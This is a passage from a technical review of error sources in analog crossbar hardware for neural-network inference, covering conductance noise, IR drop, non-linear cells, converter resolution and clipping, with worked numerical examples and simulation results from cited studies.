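Random telegraph noise is a special case of read noise in which the current jumps between a few levels. A defect in the cell captures an electron, and the conductance changes until the defect releases it. Du, Jing and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the impact of random telegraph noise-induced accuracy loss*, measured these jumps in ReRAM and simulated networks whose cells contained random numbers of such defects. Lengthening the read pulses did not improve accuracy until they lasted milliseconds, which is far too long for practical use. A slow defect stays in one state for the whole reading, so its effect does not average out, and it acts like a programming error for that product.

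Under the same noise, three networks lost at most 3 points of accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST but more than 30 on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues explain this by the gap between the highest and second-highest output scores. If the gap is small, a little noise is enough to put the wrong label first. Across their networks and datasets, accuracy losses were smaller where the average gap was large compared with its spread.

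### How cell errors add in a column

If cell i has an error ΔG_i in its conductance and receives a voltage V_i, the error in the column's current is

ΔI = Σ_i V_i ΔG_i

Suppose the errors are independent, average to zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Their variances then add. With the same voltage V on all N rows, the variance of the sum is Nσ²V², so its standard deviation is

σV√N

If cell errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, so a column with four times as many rows typically has only twice the total error. If every cell has the same conductance error δ, nothing cancels, and the total current error is δVN for N rows at voltage V.

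In a column of 400 cells with a maximum conductance of 10 µS and 0.2 volts on every row, a cell error of 1% of the maximum, or 0.1 µS, changes each cell's current by about 0.02 µA. Independent errors add up to 0.02 × √400 = 0.4 µA over the column, while a shared error of the same size adds up to 0.02 × 400 = 8 µA.

Splitting the column into smaller tiles does not reduce the total independent error. Four tiles of 100 rows have errors of 0.2 µA each, and adding their outputs digitally gives a combined error of 0.4 µA again. Small tiles reduce IR drop, but they reduce the effect of cell errors only if the ADC's steps are coarse enough to round those errors away.

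*Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture* (Moureaux, Lopes Temporao and Abreu Araujo, 2026) compared shared and independent errors in simulation. Shared errors did more harm, but both kinds grew as the square root of the number of inputs, which disagrees with the proportional growth above. This is probably because the simulation used random inputs of both signs, which let the contributions of a shared error cancel. In ResNet-50 and similar networks, a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero between layers, so most inputs are zero or positive and a shared error can build up.

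Temperature is one source of shared error. The phase-change material that Syed and colleagues used conducts better as it warms, with an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts, so warming from 25 to 35 °C would raise its conductance by about 44%. The conducting layer in their cells lowers the activation energy to about 0.10 electronvolts and the increase to about 13%.

### Why small conductances help

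Whether an error of 0.4 µA matters depends on the size of the correct output. Suppose each of the column's 400 weights is 4% of the largest weight, with a random sign. (Xiao and colleagues calculated an average conductance of 1.95% of the maximum for ResNet-50 in differential pairs. Since one cell of each pair is off, that implies a typical weight of about 4%.)

With offset storage, a weight of zero is stored as 5 µS, and these weights move the cells 0.2 µS up or down. The weight contributes 0.04 µA to each current, and 400 such contributions with random signs typically add up to 0.8 µA. In a differential pair, the same weight is stored as 0.4 µS in one cell, and the typical output is 1.6 µA. The table compares errors of 1% of the maximum conductance with errors of 1% of each cell's own conductance.

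| | Typical output | Constant error | Proportional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset storage | 0.8 µA | 0.4 µA (50%) | 0.2 µA (25%) |
| Differential pair | 1.6 µA | 0.57 µA (35%) | 0.016 µA (1%) |

Storing each weight in a pair of cells doubles the signal. If the error is the same size in every cell, the pair also increases the total error by √2, so the signal-to-error ratio improves by only √2. If the error is proportional to conductance, the ratio improves far more, because nearly all the cells are almost off and contribute almost no error.

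This advantage depends on cells having almost no conductance when they store zero. If the on/off ratio is 10, a cell that stores zero still has a conductance of 1 µS, and the proportional error in the example rises from 1% to 4.7% of the output. At a ratio of 100, it is 1.3%. A high ratio alone doesn't make a cell precise. Syed and colleagues point out that conventional phase-change cells can have ratios above 1,000 and still hold fewer stable levels than their own cells, because the conductances of conventional cells fluctuate more.

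Errors shared by all the devices also do less harm when weights are stored in pairs. If all the conductances fall by 1%, the output of a pair falls by 1%. With offset storage, the column's total current is about 400 µA, so the same fall reduces it by 4 µA, which is five times the useful signal. A reference column that drifts in the same way would cancel most of this error, but it would add its own random errors.

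Real cells lie between the two types of error. The programming error that Falcone and colleagues measured grows with conductance, but the relaxation that follows has a constant size. Flash cells come closest to a proportional error, for a physical reason that Xiao and colleagues derive. Programming sets a transistor's threshold voltage, and at low currents the cell current depends exponentially on that voltage:

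I = I₀ × e^(−cV_T)

A small error dV_T therefore changes the current by −c × I × dV_T, which is proportional to the current itself.

### Cell errors in ResNet-50

In 2021, Xiao and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories and the chipmaker Infineon, simulated both types of error in whole networks. They rounded the weights of a trained ResNet-50 to 8 bits without retraining it. They gave every cell a random error from a normal distribution and classified 1,000 ImageNet images, then repeated this ten times with new errors. The main tests assumed cells that switch off completely and left out the ADCs, so errors could accumulate over up to 4,608 inputs. They did not simulate read noise or drift.

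When the errors were constant, accuracy with offset storage fell almost to zero at an error of 1.25% of the maximum conductance. Differential pairs tolerated larger errors, but their accuracy was also close to zero at 4%. The factor of √2 in the table explains only part of this difference. Using a reference column for the offset, instead of digital subtraction, made the results worse and more variable between trials.

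With proportional errors instead of constant ones, the differential pairs tolerated more than ten times as much error as offset storage, and they lost almost no accuracy at errors below 5% if the on/off ratio was at least 100. The type of error mattered little for offset storage. Its average cell is half on, so a proportional error of 2% did about as much damage as a constant error of 1%. Proportional mapping also made the network more than a hundred times less sensitive to wire resistance.

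Network size also mattered. Of the four networks Xiao and colleagues compared, MobileNet, with 4.3 million weights, was the most sensitive, and VGG-19, with 143.7 million, tolerated proportional errors best. With constant errors, VGG-19 did worse than its size would suggest. They trace this to a layer with 25,088 inputs, which accumulates errors over a long sum. That may also explain why VGG-19 lost the most accuracy on ImageNet in the telegraph-noise simulations of Du and colleagues, although it had the most weights.

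A version of ResNet-50 that Nvidia trained at 4-bit precision tolerated errors better than the 8-bit network, even though its average conductance was almost four times as high. Its layers round the values they pass on to 16 widely spaced levels, which removes many small errors.

They also simulated a real flash cell, whose error was about 6% of its current at low currents and a smaller percentage at high ones. With differential pairs and 8-bit ADCs, ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on the full set of 50,000 images, 2.2 points below its digital accuracy. A design with offset storage lost more than 20 points on the 1,000-image set. All these figures are averages over random errors, and an unlucky or deliberately chosen pattern could reduce accuracy further.

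### Why bit slicing helps little

In the four-slice example described earlier, bit slicing improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only about 1.29. The gain is small because errors in the top slice are multiplied by 64, so they contribute 64² = 4,096 of the total 4,369 units of error variance, or 94%. Slicing doesn't make programming easier either, because a circuit must program a two-level cell as precisely as a cell with 128 levels to reach the same error in the sum.

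Slicing improves accuracy more when weights are stored as differential pairs and errors are proportional to conductance, because the top slice of most small weights is then empty and adds little error. In the flash simulation, 1-bit slices lost no accuracy, while unsliced weights lost about 2 percentage points, but the slices needed about eight times the energy and area. Splitting the input into bits reduces the effect of read noise, which differs from one bit to the next, but not of programming errors, which are the same for every bit.

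Aktukmak and Roberts (2026), in *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*, asked which place value would be best. They store a weight in two cells as b × (high digit) + (low digit), with digits from −7 to 7. At b = 1 the cells hold two copies of a value, and averaging halves the noise variance, but there are few distinct values. A larger b gives finer steps and makes the high cell's noise count for more. If η is the noise in one array's output relative to its signal, the total error is smallest at

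b = 1 + 1/(12 × 7² × η²)

For an η of 0.02 this gives 5.25. In a simulation with programming error, IR drop and ADC rounding, using the weights of two language models, the best value was 5, and the error was about 1.5 times smaller than with the common choice of 16.

Noise explains only part of that difference. The formula predicts that b = 16 trails b = 5 by only 0.3 decibels, but the simulated gap was 3.3 decibels. Base 16 also cannot represent some numbers in its range, such as 8, using two digits from −7 to 7. The formula assumes that the noise has a constant size. If the noise grows with the stored value, two equal copies are again the best choice.

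### Newer networks and cells

In 2026, Karfakis and Gupta simulated ViT-B/16 on ReRAM of the same general type that Falcone and colleagues measured, also without retraining. One day after programming, its accuracy had fallen from 84.5% to 37.4%. Some of that loss came from their 6-bit ADCs rather than from cell errors. But the relaxation Falcone and colleagues measured was only about 0.7% of the maximum conductance after ten minutes, far below the 4% at which ResNet-50 failed in the 2021 study, so that threshold evidently does not carry over to other networks and converters.

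Karfakis and Gupta point to the largest weights as one cause of sensitivity. The largest weight on an array has to fit the maximum conductance, so it sets the scale for all the others. If one weight is twice as large as the rest, the others use only half of the range, which doubles the relative effect of a constant conductance error on them. An error proportional to conductance would shrink with their conductances.

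Training with simulated errors can make accuracy losses much smaller. *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors* (2026) tested fine-tuned networks on ImageNet with simulated ReRAM errors 20 hours after programming. ResNet-18 reached 70.12%, slightly above its digital accuracy of 69.76%. The much smaller MobileNetV3-small fell from 67.21% to 65.64%, and changes in the stored weights over time caused 0.86 points of that loss.

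## Non-linear cells, loaded drivers and limited converters

A crossbar multiplies correctly only if doubling the voltage on a cell doubles its current. Many memory cells behave this way only at low voltages. In addition, a driver's output drops under the load of the array, and a converter has a finite range and few levels. These errors repeat exactly when the inputs, weights and conditions are the same.

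### Cells that depart from Ohm's law

In a ReRAM cell with a filament, the filament often stops just short of the electrode, and the current has to cross the remaining gap. For the GENIEx simulations, Chakraborty and colleagues model such a cell as

I = I₀ × e^(−d/d₀) × sinh(V/V₀)

where d is the width of the gap, d₀ is 0.25 nanometres, V₀ is 0.25 volts and I₀ is 0.1 milliamps. (They print the exponent without the minus sign, but a wider gap has to pass less current.) Programming the cell changes the gap. With these values, a gap of 0.92 nanometres gives a conductance of 10 µS at low voltage, and a gap of 1.50 nanometres gives 1 µS.

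The hyperbolic sine, sinh x, is almost equal to x when x is small, so the cell nearly obeys Ohm's law at low voltages. At higher voltages sinh grows faster, and the cell passes more current than its low-voltage conductance implies.

| Voltage | Current above Ohm's law |
|---|---|
| 0.1 V | 2.7% |
| 0.125 V | 4.2% |
| 0.25 V | 17.5% |
| 0.5 V | 81% |

A constant factor cannot correct this. If 0.25 V represents the largest input, an input half that size, at 0.125 V, produces 44% of the full current instead of 50%. If 0.5 V represents the largest input, the half-size input produces only 32%. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a 64×64 array with and without its non-linear parts, which included the transistors beside the cells. The output currents of the two simulations differed noticeably, and the difference was larger at 0.5 V than at 0.25 V.

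Non-linearity can also offset IR drop. Suppose the wires drop 10% of a 0.25 V input, so the cell receives 0.225 V. By the formula, the cell still passes 2.7% more current than Ohm's law predicts for the full 0.25 V. This is why a model with only resistors overstated the accuracy loss in the GENIEx experiments. But the result depends on how the circuit programs the cell. If it reads the cell at 0.25 V and adjusts the gap until the current at that voltage is right, the same 10% voltage loss leaves the current 12.7% too low, compared with 10% for a linear cell.

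In this formula, the gap and the voltage act separately, so every cell distorts a given input by the same factor. Without IR drop, a DAC with suitably uneven voltage steps could cancel the distortion. In real cells, however, linearity depends on conductance. According to *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance*, flash cells and filament-type cells are typically linear only at conductances above 100 µS and voltages up to 200 mV. The most conductive cells in GENIEx reach only 20 µS. Proportional mapping worsens the distortion because it puts most weights at the low end of the conductance range, where these cells are least linear.

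Most designs avoid the problem by reading at a single voltage. With 1-bit inputs, a row receives either zero or the full read voltage, so the shape of the cell's current-voltage curve between those two points does not matter. Xiao and colleagues note that this allows designers to use cells with a non-linear curve. Pulses of a fixed voltage and variable length have the same advantage. Both methods are slow, because an 8-bit input needs eight readings or a pulse of up to 255 time steps. They also avoid errors from non-linearity only if the full voltage reaches the cell, which IR drop prevents.

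The self-heating cell is an attempt to remove the non-linearity from the cell itself. Its current stays proportional to voltage up to 2 V at conductances between 1 µS and 1 mS. Programming changes the composition of a whole layer instead of a thin filament, but it needs temperatures of 300 to 400 °C inside the cell.

### The transistor and the sensing amplifier

Most arrays have a transistor in series with each cell, which lets a circuit program one cell without disturbing others. The phase-change tile that Luquin and colleagues simulated has two, because the programming voltage is more than one transistor can withstand. Even when switched on, the transistors take a small part of the read voltage. That part grows with the current, and so with the cell's conductance. The combined conductance of the cell and its transistors is therefore slightly lower than the cell's own. Luquin and colleagues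 call this lower value the apparent weight.

They calculate the apparent weight as a quadratic function of the programmed conductance G. A simple resistor model shows why. If the transistors have a resistance R, the cell and transistors together have a conductance of

G / (1 + RG) ≈ G − RG²

When R is 5 kilohms, a cell of 10 µS loses about 5% of its conductance and a cell of 1 µS loses 0.5%. Large weights shrink by a larger fraction than small ones, so no single scale factor restores them all.

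The amplifier lets the foot of the column shift by a few millivolts, which affects every cell in the column, even those with an input of zero. In this tile, a zero input holds the far end of the cell at the foot's intended 400 millivolts, so no current should flow. If the foot rises to 402 millivolts, a small current flows back through each of these cells. The error in the column's current is 2 millivolts times the column's total conductance, or about 2 µA for 1,024 cells averaging 1 µS. Columns in this tile carry up to 100 µA.

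Small products also come out with large errors when a column carries only a few microamps, because the transistors that regulate its voltage almost switch off. Luquin and colleagues add a constant bias current to keep the transistors working, which uses some extra energy.

With that bias, the apparent weight and the amplifier's shift are small next to IR drop. Adding them to a model that included only IR drop raised its error from 2.31% to 2.51%. These percentages exclude any error that scales or shifts all of a column's outputs equally, because digital logic after the ADC can correct it.

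### Drivers that sag under load

A DAC supplies current to every cell on its row. Jain and colleagues model it as a voltage divider in which the digital input sets the resistance of one resistor, R_DAC, and the other, R_PD, is fixed. The output is the voltage across R_PD. The row's cells are connected in parallel with R_PD, so the output falls as they draw more current.

Jain and colleagues find that the same digital input gives considerably different voltages for loads of 3.2 and 32 kilohms. The 3.2-kilohm load is close to the worst case for their arrays. The load is 3.1 kilohms if all 64 cells on a row have the lowest resistance, and 21.9 kilohms if they all have the highest.

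The table shows the effect for an invented DAC with an R_PD of 1 kilohm.

| R_DAC | Output without load | Loss at 32 kilohms | Loss at 3.2 kilohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kilohms | 80% of supply | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| 1 kilohm | 50% of supply | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 kilohms | 25% of supply | 2.3% | 19.0% |

Smaller inputs lose a larger share of their voltage, whereas a driver with a constant resistance would scale every input on the row by the same factor. The loss also depends on the weights, since they determine the load, so an engineer who corrected the DAC for one set of weights would have to correct it again after reprogramming the array. Each additional column adds a cell in parallel, which increases the load.

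One-bit inputs help here too, because the driver then has only two output values and the sag becomes a single factor for each row. In ISAAC, 1,024 of these drivers together use 4 milliwatts, a quarter of the power used by the eight ADCs beside them.

A DAC with several bits also rounds each input to the nearest level and clips inputs outside its range. Karfakis and Gupta simulate 8-bit DACs with a range fixed in advance, so any input above the range reaches the array as the range's largest value.

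### How many levels a sum needs

An ADC with a separate level for every sum that a column can produce would lose no information. With ISAAC's 128 rows, 2-bit cells and 1-bit inputs, the sum can be anything from 0 to 384, which is 385 values. Eight bits provide only 256 levels and nine provide 512, so Shafiee and colleagues calculated that 9 bits are needed.

For N rows, w bits per cell and v bits per input, their general rule is

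bits = log₂(N) + w + v

with one bit fewer if w or v is 1. The exception exists because multiplying by a 1-bit number does not make a number longer. The product 3 × 1 still fits in two bits, but 3 × 3 = 9 needs four.

ISAAC's encoding saves one bit by storing 3 − W in place of each weight W in any column whose weights add up to 256 or more. The largest possible sum in such a column is then 128, and digital logic recovers the correct result using the sum of the inputs.

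The required converter resolution grows quickly in designs that process more bits per conversion. With 1,024 rows, 4-bit cells and 4-bit inputs, the rule gives 18 bits. Xiao and colleagues calculate 26.2 bits for a design that stores each weight in a single cell and adds the contributions of all the input bits before converting.

Few designers build such converters, mainly because they need so much power and area. In ISAAC, even 8-bit ADCs draw most of the power and take up 48 times the area of the memory cells. For other resolutions, Shafiee and colleagues assume that the power of one part of the ADC grows exponentially with the number of bits. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a study of language models on analog hardware, stops at 10 bits for this reason and because finer steps are more sensitive to analog noise.

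The extra levels may also be useless, because cell errors make the sums inaccurate. Neighbouring values in a 2-bit cell are one unit apart, which is a third of the maximum conductance. If each cell has a random error of 1% of the maximum, or 0.03 units, the errors over 128 active rows add up to about 0.34 units. Roughly one sum in seven would then be off by more than half a unit, and even a perfect 9-bit ADC would assign it to the wrong level.

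A classifier does not need an ADC that distinguishes every level. Xiao and colleagues note that most ImageNet networks can round the values passed between layers to 8 bits with little loss. The ADC needs about the same resolution as the network if the current that reaches it is proportional to the true result, which requires differential pairs whose currents the circuit subtracts before conversion. In their simulations of this approach without cell errors, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with 7-bit ADCs, even in the design that would need 26.2 bits to distinguish every level. With offset storage, 8-bit ADCs were enough only for arrays of up to 144 rows and cells of up to 2 bits.

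### Rounding against clipping

When an ADC has few levels, spreading them over a wide range of currents leaves large gaps between them, which increases rounding errors. A narrower range makes the gaps smaller, but the ADC then reads any current outside the range as its highest or lowest level, an error known as clipping.

If the step between levels is Δ, the rounding error is spread about evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so its variance is Δ²/12 and its typical (root-mean-square) size is about 0.29Δ. Each additional bit halves the typical error. If a column's outputs have a typical size of 1 but one in 5,000 is as large as 10, the ADC can cover −10 to 10, or cover only −4 to 4 and clip the outliers. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the typical output.

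| ADC resolution | −10 to 10, rounding only | −4 to 4, rounding only | −4 to 4, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 2.3% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| 6 bits | 9.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 4 bits | 36% | 14% | 17% |

At 8 bits, clipping these outliers increases the error. At 6 bits it makes little difference, and at 4 bits it halves the error. *IMC-CLINIC* found the same trend in a language model, where clipping helped most at 8 bits, the lowest resolution tested, and less at 10.

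Real outliers are often milder than those in the example. Xiao and colleagues ran 500 images through ResNet-50 and chose ranges that held the middle 99.98% of the outputs. Clipping the remaining 0.02% barely affected accuracy. These ranges covered 10 to 20% of the largest possible signal with offset storage, but only 0.01 to 1% with differential pairs. Narrowing the range lowered the resolution the network needed by 1 to 3 bits with offset storage and 5 to 9 bits with differential pairs.

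*Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) replaces such rules of thumb with an algorithm that tries pairs of limits and keeps the pair with the best signal-to-noise ratio. A second algorithm adds one bit at a time until the ratio reaches a target. *RAELLA* (Andrulis, Emer and Sze, 2023) instead encodes the weights so that the analog sums stay near zero and need fewer levels.

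### One range for many columns

The best range differs from column to column, but many designs use one range for the whole array. Karfakis and Gupta explain that separate ranges would need reference circuits about as large as the ADC. Suppose one column's outputs lie between −8 and 8 and another's between −1 and 1. A 6-bit ADC that covers the first column has steps of 0.25, so the second column uses only 8 of the 64 levels, an effective resolution of 3 bits. A narrower range would give the second column finer steps but clip the first column's largest outputs. Karfakis and Gupta reduce this problem by mixing the outputs mathematically before conversion, which lowers the peaks.

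The ADCs in the tile of Luquin and colleagues avoid this restriction because they have an adjustable gain for each column. They measure current by counting how many times it fills a small capacitor. When one capacitor is full, a counter advances by one and a second capacitor starts to fill. At 100 µA this happens about 6 billion times a second, or about 760 times in a 127-nanosecond reading. The charge left in the last capacitor isn't counted, so the result can be up to one count too low.

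That error grows when the reading is shortened. Luquin and colleagues also tested a mode that splits each input into two pulses. The first lasts up to 15 nanoseconds and carries the upper four bits, with each count weighted by eight. The second lasts up to 7 nanoseconds and carries the lower three bits. The reading takes 22 nanoseconds instead of 127, but the charge left after the first pulse can now amount to as many as eight counts. The total error of the digital output rose by a factor of 2.6. Shortening the ordinary pulses to 22 nanoseconds would have raised it by a factor of about 7.

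### Does clipping work in real circuits?

Simulations usually treat clipping as exact, with a fixed limit and no side effects. *SMART-AIMC* (2026), which also concerns language models, disputes this. Narrowing the range in effect amplifies the signal, which makes analog noise larger relative to the ADC's steps. The distortion from clipping also varies with manufacturing, supply voltage and temperature, so a simulation cannot predict it well. The paper's design therefore does not allow clipping.

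The objection about noise matters most for high-resolution ADCs, whose steps are small. At the 4 to 8 bits common in simulations of image classifiers, rounding usually adds more error than noise does, and a design that never clipped would lose most of the savings that Xiao and colleagues found with differential pairs. Unpredictable limits are a more serious concern at any resolution, because a real chip whose limit is lower than the simulated one clips more outputs than the 0.02% that proved harmless. The stated resolution can also be lower than the number of physical bits needed. Karfakis and Gupta give theirs in effective bits, the resolution that remains after the converter's own noise and non-linearity, so a circuit with 6 effective bits needs more than 6 physical ones.

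## What it means for an error to depend on the data

Researchers often call crossbar errors data-dependent, but they use the term differently. Wire resistance is the clearest example. Chakraborty and colleagues class it, like the resistance of the drivers and sensing circuits, as a linear error that does not depend on the data. They count only non-linear cells and transistors as data-dependent. Jain and colleagues simulated arrays with these resistances and imperfect converters, and concluded that the errors depend strongly on the data. Xiao and colleagues write that voltage drops along the wires cause "input-dependent errors in the cell currents".

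In *Nonideality-Aware Training for Accurate and Robust Low-Power Memristive Neural Networks*, Joksas, Wang and colleagues (2021) sort errors by whether they preserve linearity. They classify stuck cells, programming errors and telegraph noise as preserving it, but not wire resistance. Chakraborty and colleagues say that wire resistance does preserve linearity.

Most of this disagreement comes from two different questions: whether the error changes with the input, and whether the matrix that the array applies changes with the input. For wire resistance, the error nearly always changes with the input, but whether the matrix also changes depends on the circuit.

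### Four kinds of dependence

The column of two 10 µS cells described earlier, with an exaggerated 10 kilohms in each piece of wire, has effective conductances of 7.63 µS for the far cell and 8.40 µS for the near one. The table gives its output for three inputs.

| Input | Correct current | Actual current | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 V on the far row only | 2.00 µA | 1.53 µA | 23.7% |
| 0.2 V on the near row only | 2.00 µA | 1.68 µA | 16.0% |
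| 0.2 V on both rows | 4.00 µA | 3.21 µA | 19.8% |

The error differs from row to row of the table, both in microamps and as a percentage, yet the same two conductances predict all three currents. This is a **fixed-matrix error**, meaning that one constant effective matrix reproduces it for every input. If G is the intended matrix and G′ the effective one, the error for an input V is V(G′ − G), which changes with V although G′ − G stays the same.

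An **input-dependent error**, in the strict sense, makes the effective matrix change with the input, so no constant matrix can reproduce it. Non-linear cells cause such errors because their conductance depends on the voltage. The DAC that Jain and colleagues model also causes them, because its internal resistance depends on the digital number it converts.

The error can also depend on the stored weights. If an engineer reprograms the near cell of the column from 10 µS to 1 µS and leaves the far cell alone, the wire carries less current, and the far cell's effective conductance rises from 7.63 to 8.26 µS. In any array with wire resistance, each effective weight depends on the other weights on the same wires. The array can still be described by a fixed matrix, but the matrix has to be recalculated after each reprogramming.

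*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* describes an extreme case, a simulated column whose weights are ordered from −1 to 1 and whose rows all receive the same input. The correct output is zero, but IR drop weakens the cells at the far end more than those near the foot, so the two halves no longer cancel and the output can be far from zero. The error shrinks as the order of the weights becomes more random, as it usually is in a network. In the two-cell column, if the far cell contributes +0.2 V × 7.63 µS and the near cell −0.2 V × 8.40 µS, the output is −0.15 µA instead of zero. Swapping the two weights reverses the sign of the error.

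Jain and colleagues compared how much the errors in a 64×64 array depend on the inputs and on the weights. They held the inputs fixed and simulated 1,000 random patterns of conductances, then held the conductances fixed and varied the inputs. The errors varied noticeably with the inputs, but much less than with the conductances. Any column could have the largest error, depending on the pattern.

The two-cell column suggests one reason. When no input is negative, the loss in a column's current is a weighted average of its rows' losses, so here it stays between 16.0% and 23.7% whatever the inputs. Changing the weights moves this range. With both cells at 1 µS, the rows' losses are only 2.9% and 2.0%.

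Finally, the size of random noise can depend on the input. If a cell's conductance is off by ΔG at the moment of reading and its row is at voltage V, the cell adds an error of V × ΔG to the current, so cells on a row at zero volts add none. In the earlier example of 400 rows at 0.2 V, independent cell errors of 0.1 µS added up to about 0.4 µA. With only 100 of those rows active, the errors add up to about 0.2 µA.

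When pulse length encodes the input, the noise also depends on time. Luquin and colleagues used measurements of 16,384 phase-change cells to derive how far a cell's average conductance during a pulse strays from its nominal value. The deviation was largest for high conductances and short pulses, because a longer pulse averages out some of the fluctuation. They then simplified this dependence in steps, ending with a version that uses only the average input of a whole batch, and the errors in the products stayed about the same.

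No matrix can predict a particular noisy reading, but repeating the same input and averaging the outputs removes most of the noise. Averaging does not remove the other three kinds of error.

Papers on random errors use "dependent" in yet another sense. Guo, Zhu and colleagues, in *How Do Errors Impact NN Accuracy on Non-Ideal Analog PIM?*, call a cell's random variation state-dependent if its typical size is proportional to the stored conductance, and state-independent if its typical size is constant. (PIM stands for processing in memory.) These are the proportional and constant errors of the ResNet-50 simulations described earlier. Only the typical size of a state-dependent error depends on the weights.

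### The superposition test

A fixed matrix has a property that an experimenter can check without opening the circuit. The response to two inputs applied together must equal the sum of the responses to each applied alone:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

The experimenter applies an input x and records the column currents, does the same for an input y, and then applies x + y. If the third set of currents equals the sum of the first two for every pair of inputs, one matrix describes the array. Setting y equal to x checks that doubling an input doubles the output.

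In real measurements, a constant offset at the output would make the crossbar fail the test for an uninteresting reason, so the experimenter should first subtract the output for zero input. Noise would also cause mismatches, so the experimenter should average each result over many readings.

Two cells of 100 kilohms (10 µS) each illustrate the test. Each cell has its own row, which supplies 0.2 V when active, and both feed a shared 10-kilohm wire whose foot is at 0 V. If the wire had no resistance, each active cell would contribute 2 µA.

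Suppose first that the circuit disconnects an idle row. With one row active, the resistance is 100 + 10 = 110 kΩ and the current is 0.2 V / 110 kΩ = 1.82 µA. The other row alone gives the same current, so the separate currents sum to 3.64 µA. With both rows active, the two cells in parallel have a resistance of 50 kΩ and the wire adds 10 kΩ, so the current is 0.2 V / 60 kΩ = 3.33 µA. The test fails because this is less than the sum of the separate currents.

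Now suppose the circuit holds an idle row at the common voltage, which here is 0 V, the same as the foot. With one row active, the junction where the cells meet the wire rises to 16.7 mV. The active cell passes 1.83 µA, of which 1.67 µA reaches the foot and 0.17 µA flows through the idle cell to its row.

| | One row alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle row disconnected | 1.82 µA | 3.64 µA | 3.33 µA |
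| Idle row at common voltage | 1.67 µA | 3.33 µA | 3.33 µA |

With the idle row at the common voltage, the error does not depend on the data, because each cell has an effective conductance of 8.33 µS for every input. In the other circuit, a cell's effective conductance drops from 9.09 µS to 8.33 µS when its neighbor is also active.

The circuit that fails the superposition test is the more accurate of the two. It loses 9.1% with one row active, while the circuit that passes loses 16.7%. An array with large errors can pass because the test only checks whether the error is predictable in a particular way.

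The formula for a sensing resistance, given earlier, also covers a shared wire of resistance R. Each cell has an effective conductance of

G / (1 + R × S)

where S is the total conductance of all the cells connected to the wire. If idle rows stay connected, S is a constant. If they do not, S counts only the active cells and changes with every input vector.

The difference can be large in a long column. The next table is for a column of 256 rows, with the active rows spread evenly along it. As in the earlier calculation, it uses RxNN's column wire and most conductive cells.

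| Active rows | Loss, idle rows disconnected | Loss, idle rows at common voltage |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 32% | 32% |
| 128 | about 19% | 32% |
| 64 | about 11% | 32% |

Classifiers with ReLU functions feed many zeros into their arrays, and the number of zeros differs from image to image. An array that disconnects rows whose input is zero therefore scales its outputs by a factor that varies with the image.

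Luquin and colleagues compare both arrangements for their phase-change tile. In gate switching, the input pulse turns on the transistor beside the cell, and when the pulse ends, the transistor cuts the cell off. In drain switching, the transistor stays on, the pulse arrives at its far terminal, and the row driver returns that terminal to the common voltage afterwards. They chose drain switching, which had a lower error and was slightly more energy-efficient (37.75 against 35.15 trillion operations per second per watt).

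In the circuit that Xiao and colleagues simulate, all the cells draw current from one shared supply, so an input probably reaches its cell only through a switch. If so, idle cells are disconnected, and "input-dependent" is strictly correct. Chakraborty and colleagues apply their inputs as voltages on the rows, so they are also right to describe wire resistance as linear in their arrays.

Their other label, "non-data dependent", is misleading because the error still varies with the input and the weights. Joksas and colleagues' claim that no disturbance of the conductances can represent line resistance also needs a qualification. It holds for arrays that disconnect idle rows, and it holds if "disturbing" means adding independent random noise to each cell, since IR drop shifts neighboring cells together. But where every row stays connected, RxNN's derivation gives a disturbed matrix that reproduces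 the effect of the wires exactly.

The outcome can also depend on which inputs the experimenter tries. An array of non-linear cells fails the test when the experimenter doubles a voltage. It passes if the inputs are 1-bit and the wires have no resistance, because each cell then has only one possible non-zero current.

Converter errors depend on the data in principle, because rounding isn't additive. If two currents are each 0.4 of an ADC step, each rounds to zero, but their sum rounds to one step. Clipping is worse than rounding. When the hardware-aware training study tested an input range that was too narrow, the error in the products exceeded 35% of the size of the correct result, compared with about 15% for its standard phase-change array. Even with a wider range, the outputs could saturate when the inputs resembled the stored weights, and training tends to produce such inputs.

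### Is IR drop linear?

Luquin and colleagues describe IR drop as deterministic but "non-linear". They add that it changes during a reading and depends on all the inputs the array receives at the same time. Both points are true of their tile, but neither makes a circuit non-linear.

In their column model, a row with a non-zero input connects one cell of its pair to 600 millivolts and the other to 200. A row with a zero input connects both cells to 400 millivolts, the voltage of the foot. Every cell stays connected, so the inputs change only the voltages. At each moment the column is a network of fixed resistors, and its current is a fixed weighted sum of the row voltages.

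The current changes during a reading because the pulses have different lengths. In the circuit with two 100-kilohm cells, if row 1 is active for 20 nanoseconds and row 2 for only the first 10, with idle rows at the common voltage, the foot of the column receives 3.33 µA for 10 nanoseconds and then 1.67 µA for another 10, a total charge of 50 femtocoulombs. Superposition still holds, since the two pulses applied separately deliver 33.3 and 16.7 femtocoulombs, which also add up to 50.

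If the circuit disconnects idle rows instead, the two pulses deliver 51.5 femtocoulombs when applied together and 54.5 when applied separately. Luquin and colleagues decided against this method, called gate switching.

Real non-linearity could enter their tile in other places:

- The transistors beside the cells do not behave like fixed resistors. Their resistance depends on the voltages at their terminals, which differ between positive, negative and zero inputs. The column model treats the loss in the transistors as a function of the stored conductance alone, so only the full circuit simulation would show this.
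- The amplifier lets the foot of the column shift by a few millivolts. A shift proportional to the current would act like a resistor and stay linear. Luquin and colleagues take the shift from a lookup table instead, so it may not be proportional.
- The ADC has separate circuits for positive and negative currents. If their gains differ after calibration, the output has a kink at zero. The charge that remains uncounted at the end of a reading adds a rounding error.

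Together these effects are probably small. The errors given earlier were 2.54% for the full circuit and 2.31% for IR drop alone. If the other effects are independent of IR drop, everything else contributes √(2.54² − 2.31²), or about 1.1%, and part of that comes from the fixed loss in the transistors.

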